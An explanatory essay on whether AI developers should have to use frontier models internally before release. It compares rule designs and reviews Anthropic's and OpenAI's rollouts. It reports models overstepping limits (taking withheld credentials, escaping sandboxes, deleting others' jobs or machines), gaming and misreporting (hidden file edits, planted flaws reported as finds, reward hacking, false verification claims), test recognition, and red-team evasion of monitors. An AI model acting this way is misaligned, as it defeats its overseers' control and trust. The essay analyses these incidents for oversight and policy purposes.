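# Should AI Developers Be Required to Deploy Frontier Systems Internally Before External Release?

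## What would a requirement to deploy internally first mean?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The companies that build such models usually have their own staff use a new one before outsiders can. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues noted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies and governments might govern this period of internal use. If internal deployment were required first, the law would forbid any outside access until the company's staff had used the model for some minimum time.

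Requiring internal deployment first is appealing because a fault that turns up in the developer's own office will usually do less harm than one in a bank or a hospital. But a frontier model can write code, run experiments and help to build its own successor, so keeping it inside the company for longer also prolongs powerful use that nobody outside can see.

### One model, from checkpoint to public

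While an imaginary model called Heron is in training, its developer regularly saves copies of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. These copies are called checkpoints, and only the engineers who run the training can access them. If the engineers have properly sealed the practice problems and simulated computers that Heron trains on, Heron can't reach anything else.

Once a checkpoint looks good enough to use, safety testers get it first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a real example. The company held this model back from general release, largely because of its skill at hacking. For 24 hours, Anthropic let only a small testing group use the model and kept it out of the internal tools in which models act on their own. During that time, specialists in security, alignment (whether a model pursues the ends its developers intended) and interpretability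 (what goes on inside the model) ran about a dozen quick assessments.

Next, a few dozen researchers start using Heron on the company's real systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists permissions that a company may give an internal model but never gives a model it serves to customers: reading the company's private code, writing to experimental code, and launching training runs. Some researchers may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. This is the first step at which Heron can do AI research and development (AI R&D), and so speed up work on its successor.

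Then the whole staff gets access. Heron fixes bugs, drafts contracts and searches internal documents for people who have never trained a model. In 2025, Stix and colleagues found no public evidence of how broad a model's permissions are by this stage. They reasoned that a model that helps to train its successor would probably need a lot of computing power, and that without deliberate limits it might be able to read or even alter weights and the software meant to oversee it.

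After the staff, selected partners get access to Heron. They use it through an interface that meters and logs their requests, so they cannot change its weights, and Heron works on their systems instead of the developer's. For example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Giving partners access already counts as external release, since that term covers access by anyone outside the developer.

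The last stage is public release, when any number of strangers can use Heron for any purpose. The developer now relies on training the model to refuse harmful requests, on content filters and on usage limits, and Heron has access to whatever its users connect it to. The public version may differ somewhat from the one the partners received. For example, Anthropic (2026) released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of a single model.

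Widening access in steps like this, with a chance to stop or turn back at each one, is a staged rollout. The number of users grows with each step, but Heron has the most power over the developer's own systems when staff use it, and much less when outsiders do.

### Internal deployment, testing and dogfooding

Stix and colleagues, most of them at the safety organisation Apollo Research, define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper distinguish it from development, the stage when the tool exists but is not yet used to do a job. Legal writers also use the term loosely. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) uses it for any use within the provider's organisation.

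Because the Apollo definition includes the word "exclusively", Heron's internal deployment ends on the day the first partner logs in, even if Heron goes on writing the company's training code for another year. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) drops this condition and counts any model that does privileged tasks inside the developer, whether or not customers can also use it. The wider definition makes more sense for a duty to report or to monitor, because the risky work does not stop at release. An internal-first rule needs the narrower one, because it has to measure how long only staff have had the model.

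In a test, the model works on a set problem and the tester knows roughly what to look for. In deployment, it does real work that somebody wants done, so if Heron deletes the wrong files, a colleague could lose an experiment instead of some dummy files. Some tests closely resemble deployment. During the 24-hour window, Anthropic replayed a week of real staff requests to Mythos Preview, but this was still a test because the model ran offline and its actions had no real consequences. The company later judged that the exercise had put too little pressure on the model in long sessions of independent work. Part of the problem was inherent in restricting access to a few people, which also limits the variety of situations the model encounters.

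The term "pre-deployment testing" causes confusion because, in company safety policies, it has often meant testing before *public* deployment, which can happen well after staff have started using the model. METR, which evaluates frontier models, made this its main complaint in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It pointed out that testing just before release comes too late if an employee has already misused the model or an AI agent has already misbehaved on the company's machines.

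In the software industry, dogfooding means that a company's staff use its unreleased product for real work, partly to find faults. The New Republic traces the first recorded use to 1988, when the Microsoft executive Paul Maritz wrote to a colleague that they would have to eat their own dog food and test a new product themselves. According to GeekWire's *Eat your own dog food*, the phrase spread through the industry in the 1990s and 2000s as shorthand for internal testing and for confidence in one's product.

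Dogfooding carries over imperfectly to AI, because an unfinished model may do things that an unfinished spreadsheet program would not, such as search for a password. Stix and colleagues worry that developers will discover what their models can do, including harmful abilities, through dogfooding instead of systematic evaluation. Internal deployment also isn't always dogfooding. If Heron works on research code overnight and nobody reads the logs, the company gets the work but learns little about Heron's faults. A law that only counted days of internal use would still count that time toward the requirement.

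### Three rules on one calendar

An internal-first rule is one of three kinds of minimum period a law could set. Only the other two were under debate in late 2026.

- An internal-first rule forbids a developer to give outsiders a model until its own staff have used it for a minimum period.
- A testing-first rule forbids some or all internal use of a new model until the developer has tested it or held it back for a minimum period.
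- A public-first rule forbids a developer to use a model in AI R&D until the public has had access to it, in some versions for a minimum period.

Rules that require testing before internal deployment differ in how much internal use they block. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), calls for a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) describes a rule that would stop a significantly stronger model only from enhancing the capabilities of future models, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that would stop all internal use except safety testing.

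In this example, with no rule, tests of Heron begin on day 0. The research group starts using it on day 10 and immediately puts it to work on its successor. All staff get access on day 20, partners on day 60 and the public on day 80. Every minimum period is 90 days. The internal-first period starts when all staff have access, the testing-first period on day 0, and the public-first period at public release. The example also assumes that the developer keeps its usual order and spacing of steps wherever it can. The table gives the day each use begins.

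| Rule | Building the next model | Other work by all staff | Partners | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum period | 10 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Internal-first | 10 | 20 | 110 | 130 |
| Testing-first, AI R&D only | 90 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Testing-first, all internal use | 90 | 100 | 140 | 160 |
| Public-first | 170 | 20 | 60 | 80 |

The internal-first rule delays outsiders' access to Heron by 50 days without delaying anything inside the company. It also means that Heron helps to build its successor for 100 days, rather than 50, before any outsider has tried it. Under both the narrow testing-first rule and the public-first rule, partners and the public get Heron on the original dates, while the AI researchers wait.

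The strict testing-first rule pushes everything back, but its wording restricts only internal use. The late dates for outsiders come from assuming that the developer keeps its usual order. The length of the wait matters as much as the rule's design. annawang would start with a ten-day wait, which would leave Heron's original calendar unchanged.

Under the public-first rule, each day by which a developer brings public release forward also brings research use forward by a day. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes the 90-day version used here. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, asks for no minimum, only that developers restrict their internal R&D to released models, which would let Heron start on its successor on day 80. An internal-first rule gives developers no such reason to release early, because an earlier release could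 not bring research use forward.

None of these waits stops AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) argues that under the testing-first rule, researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The dates in the table show delays to Heron, and the delay to the field could be shorter or longer.

Although these rules are argued for as alternatives, they are largely compatible. A legislature could pass both the internal-first rule and the narrow testing-first rule, and their waiting periods would overlap. Staff would use Heron for ordinary work from day 20, researchers would use it to help build its successor from day 90, and partners would get it on day 110. Combining the internal-first rule with the public-first rule would be slower, because the public-first period could not start until the internal-first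 period had ended and the public had the model. Heron could then help to build its successor only from day 220.

Any internal-first law would also have to specify which version of Heron the 90 days apply to, because models change while staff use them. Anthropic adjusted the training of Mythos Preview at several points after seeing what earlier versions did in internal use, and nearly all the significant incidents involved those earlier versions. If the 90 days apply to one exact set of weights, every fix restarts the period, which gives the developer a reason to leave faults unfixed. If they apply to the whole model family, the version released to the public may have had only a week of internal use. The same choice arises in annawang's testing-first proposal, which allows a middle course where the period starts with any checkpoint sufficiently similar to the one finally deployed. That seems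 the most workable option for an internal-first rule too, but someone would have to judge what counts as similar.

### Regulation without a clock

A fourth option regulates safeguards and disclosure without setting a minimum period of internal deployment. METR, for example, recommends that companies test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use, secure the weights, monitor what the model does inside the company, publish their policy for making these decisions, and protect whistleblowers. In a more detailed proposal, Stix and colleagues want companies to check a model for scheming (the covert pursuit of ends its developers did not intend) before internal use, set tiers of access for employees, create a board to oversee internal deployment, and share safety documentation with government agencies. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026)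 describes a more recent proposal from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which focuses on disclosure of how firms use AI to develop new models.

This option need not change any date on Heron's calendar. It changes the conditions under which the research group starts on day 10: which tests came first, who reads the logs, what Heron may access, and which officials know that it exists. If the tests take longer than ten days, they delay the start. The option can also be easily combined with a waiting period. In the passages that Lifland quotes, Amodei's outline combines the waiting period with compulsory risk assessments at each new internal deployment and outside evaluators who have roughly the access of an employee.

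One weakness of disclosure, as Kwon and Casper describe, is that regulators learn about a purely internal product mostly from the company they are meant to regulate. It doesn't generate the user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from rivals that a public product does. The clocks have the same weakness, because an official who cannot tell when staff began to use Heron, or how much they used it, cannot tell whether the 90 days are up.

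### Evidence and compulsion

Arguments about internal deployment often conflate the factual question of whether a period of internal use is good evidence that a model is safe to release with the question of whether a law should require such a period.

Even if internal use is informative, it does not follow that the law should require it. A careful developer already has reason to do it, so a legal minimum would affect only companies that would otherwise have stopped sooner. Gathering the evidence also carries risk, as the Mythos Preview case illustrates. Anthropic reports that its 24-hour tests missed the most concerning behaviour, which it discovered only when staff used the model under monitoring. But in several of those incidents, early versions of the model obtained credentials that the company had deliberately withheld, and Anthropic admits that it did not know the level of risk when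 it first let staff use those versions. A longer compulsory period would leave more time for such incidents to happen as well as for developers to notice them.

Answering no to the first question also leaves the second open. Someone who thinks internal use reveals little about what outside users will do with a model might still want a mandatory delay before release, so that software maintainers can patch their systems or governments can prepare. But that is a reason to delay public release, which a law could require without allowing staff to use the model at all.

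## How do AI companies stage the rollout of a new model today?

Frontier developers already voluntarily do much of what an internal-first rule would require. In *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues report that developers usually test and revise a model internally for weeks or months before a possible public release. Companies differ in how long they wait, what they check before giving staff access, which outsiders get access next, and how much they disclose. Anthropic has published the date its staff got access to one model, and OpenAI has described an internal deployment that it had to halt. For most other developers, the best evidence is a questionnaire that several of them left partly or entirely blank.

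AI companies were holding models back before people worried about what the models might do inside the company. In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over about nine months, starting with the smallest. According to thezvi in *Claude Mythos*, OpenAI delayed the release as a general precaution because it did not know what effect text on demand would have. By the time of GPT-4, the delay was largely a period of internal use, with staff using the model for six months before its release.

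### Claude Mythos Preview, from staff to partners

The rollout of Claude Mythos Preview is unusually well documented. Most of what follows comes from Anthropic. Some dates come from *Overview*, the opening page of a wiki about the model's system card, and from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
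| By 24 February | A small group tests an early version for 24 hours | Anthropic |
| 24 February | Staff get that early version | Anthropic |
| Before 7 April | Outside testers, including government organisations, evaluate the model | Inferred, because the system card draws on their results |
| 7 April | Anthropic publishes the system card, which explains that only selected partners will get the model | *Overview* for the date |
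| June | Anthropic releases a successor in two forms, one for the public and one for partners | Future of Life Institute for the month |

Maheshwari and colleagues say the internal period lasted "at least six weeks", and 24 February to 7 April is exactly six weeks. Staff probably had sole access for less time than that, because outside testers had the model before the system card came out. Read literally, a ban on outside access during the internal period would stop a developer from sharing the model with a government testing institute, so an internal-first law would need an exemption for evaluators.

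Anthropic arranged the 24-hour review, its first, because early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable. The review was meant only to provide assurance that the model would not cause damage when it interacted with the company's own infrastructure. Staff presumably got earlier Claude models without such a review, though some tests may have been run first.

The six weeks of staff use then became part of the evaluation. Mythos Preview scored at or near the maximum on many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company relied partly on staff reports of the model's strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic calls these reports "inherently subjective". It also admits that it found oversights late in the process that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities.

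Anthropic chose to release the model only to partners. The company states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the model from the public. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, the policy does require it to publish a discussion of how the model changes the company's last risk assessment. Anthropic concluded that the risk from misalignment was very low but higher than for its previous models. The review, the length of the internal period and the choice of partners therefore all rested on the company's judgement about one model, and it could judge differently next time.

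If a required 90-day period of internal deployment had started on 24 February, partners could not have received Mythos Preview until 25 May, nearly seven weeks after the announcement. Those partners were getting it to find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers found them.

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the public configuration of Mythos Preview's successor, with extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it, beginning with those in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview. Anthropic had controlled the risk from Mythos Preview in the spring by limiting who had access, but it opened the successor to everyone and limited what most people could do with it.

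### OpenAI's pause and its new safeguards

OpenAI's clearest example of a rollback involves a model that its own staff were using. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI first allowed limited, monitored internal use. It paused access after the model did things that existing tests had not caught, including getting around the restrictions of its sandbox, the closed-off computing environment in which it ran.

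Before restoring it, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session, rather than judging each action separately, and can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

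Staff regained limited access several weeks before OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026. By then, OpenAI had seen no further serious circumvention. The evidence for restoring access was modest, because the replays could not perfectly reproduce the original situations and OpenAI decided what counted as low severity. But the company had withdrawn access and made changes before restoring it.

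OpenAI's formal policy was slower to address internal use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, quotes the two thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards against severe harm before deployment and suitable security during development. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked companies what safety testing they required before broad internal deployment. OpenAI pointed to its rule for Critical models and added that it had no models at that level.

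By the institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI had come to consider internal deployment a meaningful source of risk once a model reached High capability in cybersecurity. In its view, such a model might plausibly succeed in copying itself out of the company or sabotaging research if it was inclined to do so and could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI also described a monitor that reads the full history of all standard internal coding agents, including their reasoning. But its formal commitments on timing remained loose. Under its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, including after deployment.

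Two events that summer led to stricter controls. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI also began halting any flagged process that staff could not clear as a false alarm within 30 minutes. It estimated that the new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

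A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The first check would then happen during training, before staff can use the model.

On 18 November 2026, the company brought its safeguards together in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers three stages:

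- **Research.** OpenAI keeps models in sandboxed environments. Training takes place without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, as a Japanese news report explains: 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The same report describes a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.
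- **Internal deployment.** OpenAI tests the model's alignment and watches its behaviour closely. The monitoring covers all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).
- **External deployment.** The safeguards here address misuse and misalignment at the scale of public use.

August's 30 minutes is the most time staff may take to decide whether an alert is real. The shutdown takes 35 seconds once someone orders it, but that speed is of limited use if staff decide late.

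### Who tests before most staff get access

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has asked companies in three surveys whether outside safety tests finished before or after "broad internal deployment". The 2026 edition defines this as many teams having access for normal use. Companies could also answer "partial", which meant that broad internal deployment came after outside tests of scheming, offensive hacking, and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested).

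| Survey | Companies taking part | Before | Partial | After | No answer to this question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Late 2025 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 (OpenAI) | 2 |
| Mid-2026 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 (OpenAI) | 3 |

OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) took part in mid-2025, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind had joined them by the end of the year. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called this a win for transparency. Three of the eight companies the institute assessed that winter still did not take part. In 2026, Meta joined but xAI dropped out, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and the French company Mistral did not respond.

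These answers are weaker evidence about safety than they might seem. A company that answered "after" may have run its own tests before staff used the model, because the question covers only outside tests. Some staff could also have been using the model at a company that answered "before", since the survey separates broad deployment from "development access", in which specific teams test a model or develop it further. For example, a research team could have used it to write training code for weeks before the outside tests finished. The answers are also self-reported, and the 2026 edition covers evidence only up to 3 June, before OpenAI's summer changes.

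A second question was about the testing companies require before broad internal deployment. In late 2025, one company had no formal risk-management requirements, while another required the same effort as for external release. In 2026, one company reported formal requirements less strict than those for external release. That year, the institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than after.

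Timing is another reason for an internal-first rule to exempt evaluators. Finishing outside tests before most staff get access is the more cautious order, and without the exemption the rule would push companies that do this towards OpenAI's order.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Google DeepMind has added internal deployment to its Frontier Safety Framework, and it told the Future of Life Institute that every policy the framework requires is in operation. However, the institute's reviewers could not tell which body inside the company could halt a deployment independently of its executives, a power that a rollback depends on. Google DeepMind also acknowledged that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the tested and released versions, but the model card summary did not mention them. An internal-first law would need to define "the same model" precisely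 enough to cover small changes like these.

METR quotes Meta's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if the company cannot reduce the risk. The version of Meta's framework that METR examined in December 2025 covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, but not AI R&D, which is one of the main reasons to worry about internal use. Meta has since published a more detailed framework with provisions on loss of control. Meta told the institute that it released the same version of its latest flagship model that had gone through its final safety evaluations.

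Less is known about xAI, the developer of Grok. In mid-2025, it told the Future of Life Institute that it had no formal risk-management requirements for internal deployment, although it logged internal use and kept the records for at least 30 days. METR's comparison did not list xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development or with set times for evaluations. The institute's 2026 reviewers found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's risk thresholds to a decision about deployment. On this evidence, xAI could give its staff a newly trained Grok model without any formal check, though it may have checks that it does not publish.

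Among the Chinese developers, Z.ai has disclosed the most. In mid-2025, it reported formal risk management for internal deployment, though less strict than for external release. It also said it had every safeguard on the institute's list, from logging all internal use to live monitoring that can edit suspicious outputs. That would make its internal controls among the most extensive any company reported, but Z.ai has not published a safety framework that outsiders could use to check the claim. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have not published one either, and neither answered the 2026 survey. None of the twelve companies in METR's comparison is Chinese.

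These disclosures contain no figure for how long any of the companies uses a model internally before release. The institute's survey has three questions on internal deployment, but none covers its length. METR found nine elements that recur across the companies' policies, and a minimum period of internal use is not among them. Any estimate of a typical period for the industry must therefore be inferred from a few cases, mainly GPT-4's six months and Mythos Preview's six weeks. Those two cases are more than three years apart, and one period is about four times as long as the other, so they give a legislator little help in choosing a number.

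### Partners before the public

Giving partners early access can serve purposes that staff use cannot, such as letting Mythos Preview's partners repair their software. Anthropic made that decision itself, but by the summer of 2026 the US government was also influencing who got access first.

The Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that each customer would need approval for access, according to The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. The outlet described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*, the limited preview was meant to allow time to assess the model's capabilities, and GPT-5.6 became available to the public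 on 9 July.

The Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5 within days of its public release in June, under an export-control directive citing national security. The government later lifted the restrictions. The two cases show that officials can still have unanswered questions about a model at launch, even after it has spent weeks inside a company. They also show that developers no longer decide alone the order in which outsiders get access. An internal-first law would therefore have to accommodate government requests that might call for giving some outsiders access earlier and others later.

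Fable 5 could be suspended because it runs on servers that Anthropic controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights, as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have done for many of their models, cannot recall the copies that other people have. For those releases, the internal period is the developer's last chance to fix a serious fault in every copy.

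## Which failures does internal use catch?

Internal use is best at catching failures that arise during long, ordinary tasks, when a model with working tools meets an obstacle. The model may use access it wasn't given, wreck someone else's work or report a step it never carried out. Most of the published evidence concerns Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI has published a smaller amount.

### What ordinary work adds to a test

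Developers automate much of their safety testing. In Anthropic's behavioural audit, one AI model plays the user and simulates the computer environment, and the model under test responds. Anthropic found that long sessions on networked computers are hard to imitate this way, and Mythos Preview's worst behaviour occurred in such sessions. The simulating model has to keep an invented server consistent for hundreds of steps, which is unnecessary when the server is real.

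Real work also goes wrong in ways nobody planned. Mythos Preview was most likely to try to get around a restriction when it lacked access its task required, or when an outage or software bug stopped it from finishing. A tester could create those conditions on purpose but would have to think of them first, whereas they arise often in an office because tools break and people forget to grant permissions.

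The amount of use matters too. If a model misbehaves once in every 10,000 responses, a test of 1,000 responses has only about a 10% chance of showing the fault even once (1 − 0.9999^1000). Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 responses, or about 1.5 million if the fault occurs twice in a million responses. But volume can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview included tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts. The tests were also too unlike the work the model does in internal use.

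Staff are good at reporting what a model did wrong. A researcher whose experiment has vanished knows what the model was supposed to do and can find the log. Staff are less reliable about how capable a model is, because it is harder to confirm that a model has made a discovery than that a file is missing. In the first weeks of internal use, some of Anthropic's staff credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions, but the claims did not hold up.

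A developer can also withdraw a faulty version from its own staff within hours, because no customer has built a product on it. If the developer has logged the model's actions, engineers can recreate the situation where it failed and see what the next version does. OpenAI did this with the long-running model whose access it paused.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic found evidence of unstated suspicion in Mythos Preview's internal activity in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that when researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this suspicion, some misbehaviour rose modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. The suspicion had therefore made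 the test results look somewhat better than they should have.

Test recognition can also make harmful behaviour in a test harder to interpret. After Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic rebuilt one of the scenarios as a simulation and ran two newer models through it. Both still took harmful actions at rates the company found concerning, but only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The result therefore doesn't show what they would do on a real network. OpenAI also lists test recognition among the limits of its alignment evaluations for GPT-6 Astra.

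Staff use largely avoids the problem of models recognizing tests, because the work is real. Anthropic relies on monitored internal use as its main answer to this problem and calls the resulting data "inherently immune" to it. That is a little too strong, because a model that knows it is doing real work may also know that someone will read its logs. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently well-informed model could in principle predict some of the gaps in the company's monitoring.

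### What monitoring found in Mythos Preview

While staff used Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked what its agents had done in two steps. The checks ran after the fact, so they could reveal misbehaviour but not prevent it. In the first step, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the traffic, as Anthropic describes:

- One monitor read the model's output and reasoning for most internal users. It covered all such traffic from the most common agent tools and 5% of other traffic in which the model appeared to be using tools.
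- Another monitor also read the prompts. It took a 25% sample of the exchanges in which an agent from those common tools acted on something. Because sessions usually contain many actions, Anthropic says this covered most of the prompts.

The second step removed common false alarms and summarised the most worrying remaining cases. Researchers then read about 50 sessions a week themselves.

Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. It published rates instead of totals, but to find even one cover-up at that rate, it must have screened more than a million transcripts. Researchers reading 50 sessions a week would have read about 300 in the six weeks between staff access and the announcement.

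The table shows the main kinds of misbehaviour that the monitoring found. A completion is a single model response, so one session can contain many.

| What the model did | How often | Still present in the final version? |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a restriction to finish its task | Under 1 in 10,000 completions | Yes, to a lesser extent |
| Started another agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Under 1 in 10,000 completions | Yes, to a lesser extent |
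| Acted with clear dishonesty, for example by planting a software flaw in a sandbox and reporting it as a find | Under 2 in a million completions | No clear case |
| Put confidential material on web pages that outsiders could open | Under 2 in a million completions | Yes, very occasionally |
| Tried to manipulate an AI judge that kept rejecting its work | Fewer than 10 cases | No case found |

These rates count only what the monitors detected and give little indication of severity. A handful of the cases were serious. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single unproductive evaluation. It ended all similar evaluations, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful. Another time, it posted an internal user's code on a public page. It also found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit and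 kept those edits out of the change history.

Anthropic adjusted the training while staff were still using the model, added filters against leaks of confidential material, and wrote new tests for the faults it had seen. Staff still reported a milder form of the same problem in the final version, in which the model kept trying to complete a task when it should have waited for a person.

The apparent disappearance of cover-ups is weaker evidence of improvement. If a fault occurs in one session in a million, a new version with the same fault rate has a 37% chance of running a million sessions without it. To judge the improvement, readers would need to know how many sessions the final version had run.

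### What staff notice and what monitors notice

When a model destroys someone's work, that person will probably complain. Concealment is less likely to have an obvious victim, and Anthropic's monitoring found several instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. The monitoring did worse with two accidents in which Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first step flagged both, but the second step, which focused on higher-risk behaviour, did not pass them on to a researcher. Anthropic must have learned of them some other way, perhaps from the people whose computing jobs were deleted.

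Anthropic also tested the monitoring with deliberate attacks. It inserted five transcripts from a staged exercise into a day's traffic, and four reached the final stage. A METR staff member also spent three weeks trying to defeat the system. The monitor used during early internal deployment, when staff had the least reliable versions of the model, caught about half of the medium-effort strategies. Its replacement caught about three-quarters. The best strategy got past both monitors almost every time.

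Those attacks came from someone trying to beat the monitor. When Mythos Preview tried to get round restrictions in real use, the attempts Anthropic detected were never subtle and often failed. The monitoring seems well suited to catching clumsy attempts like these, but it provides much less assurance about a model that is deliberately hiding what it is doing.

In a separate exercise, Anthropic trained a model to insert bugs into code only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic's alignment audit missed this behaviour, but its monitoring detected it. However, Anthropic's staff did not use models in a way that would have triggered the behaviour, so weeks of internal use would have given the monitor nothing to detect unless their working habits had changed.

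Monitoring staff use also can't catch failures in activity that the monitors don't cover. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its work on containment and monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. By the end of August, it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.

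### Warnings before staff use, and faults that survive it

Some of these faults had already appeared in training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one, and adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Engineers went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared and changed the training tasks. The company did not need internal use to catch this.

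Anthropic reports that reviews of the training records also showed the model trying to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeding in about 0.01%. The company had noticed loosely similar reward hacking before staff got access, but could not tell how it would carry over to real use. Staff use showed that a habit learned on practice problems could lead a model to take real credentials and alter real files. A developer that took the training evidence more seriously might have restricted the model's access from the start, but it would still have been guessing how severe the behavior would be.

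A developer may find a fault through internal use and still be unable to remove it. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, described "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal pilot use, as quoted by NDTV, meaning that the model went after login credentials. Anthropic judged the overall risk very low and released the model. Early versions of Mythos Preview then did the same kind of thing more skillfully. Internal use of Opus 4.6 had alerted Anthropic to the problem, but requiring that use to last a fixed number of days would not have solved it.

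### Reusing staff work as a test

OpenAI also uses its staff's work as material for testing new models. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the model went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did. Some examples came from a simulation based on internal traffic. In one, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so without asking it chose three others and shut down the processes running on them. The model also wrongly recorded in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation. OpenAI released the model with safeguards.

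For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than Sol, so some of the drop in flags could reflect misbehaviour that was harder to detect. OpenAI added misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools, using a system similar to its internal one.

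Simulations like these offer some of the benefits of internal use without giving a new model access to live systems. They require records of earlier staff work, but staff need not have used the new model. If the simulations were realistic enough, a developer could learn much of what it needed before anyone started using the model, which would weaken the case for a long compulsory internal period. They are not yet that realistic. OpenAI's replays for its long-running model were imperfect, and Anthropic's replay of staff requests did not reveal Mythos Preview's worst behaviour.

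### Who chooses which catches to publish

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies, which decide which of the failures they catch to publish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* finds little guidance on what specific information they should release. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its April risk update for safety and commercial reasons. It made the removed text available to its technical staff and planned to show it to some outside reviewers, who would comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. This provides some check on the redactions, but not on incidents the company never wrote up.

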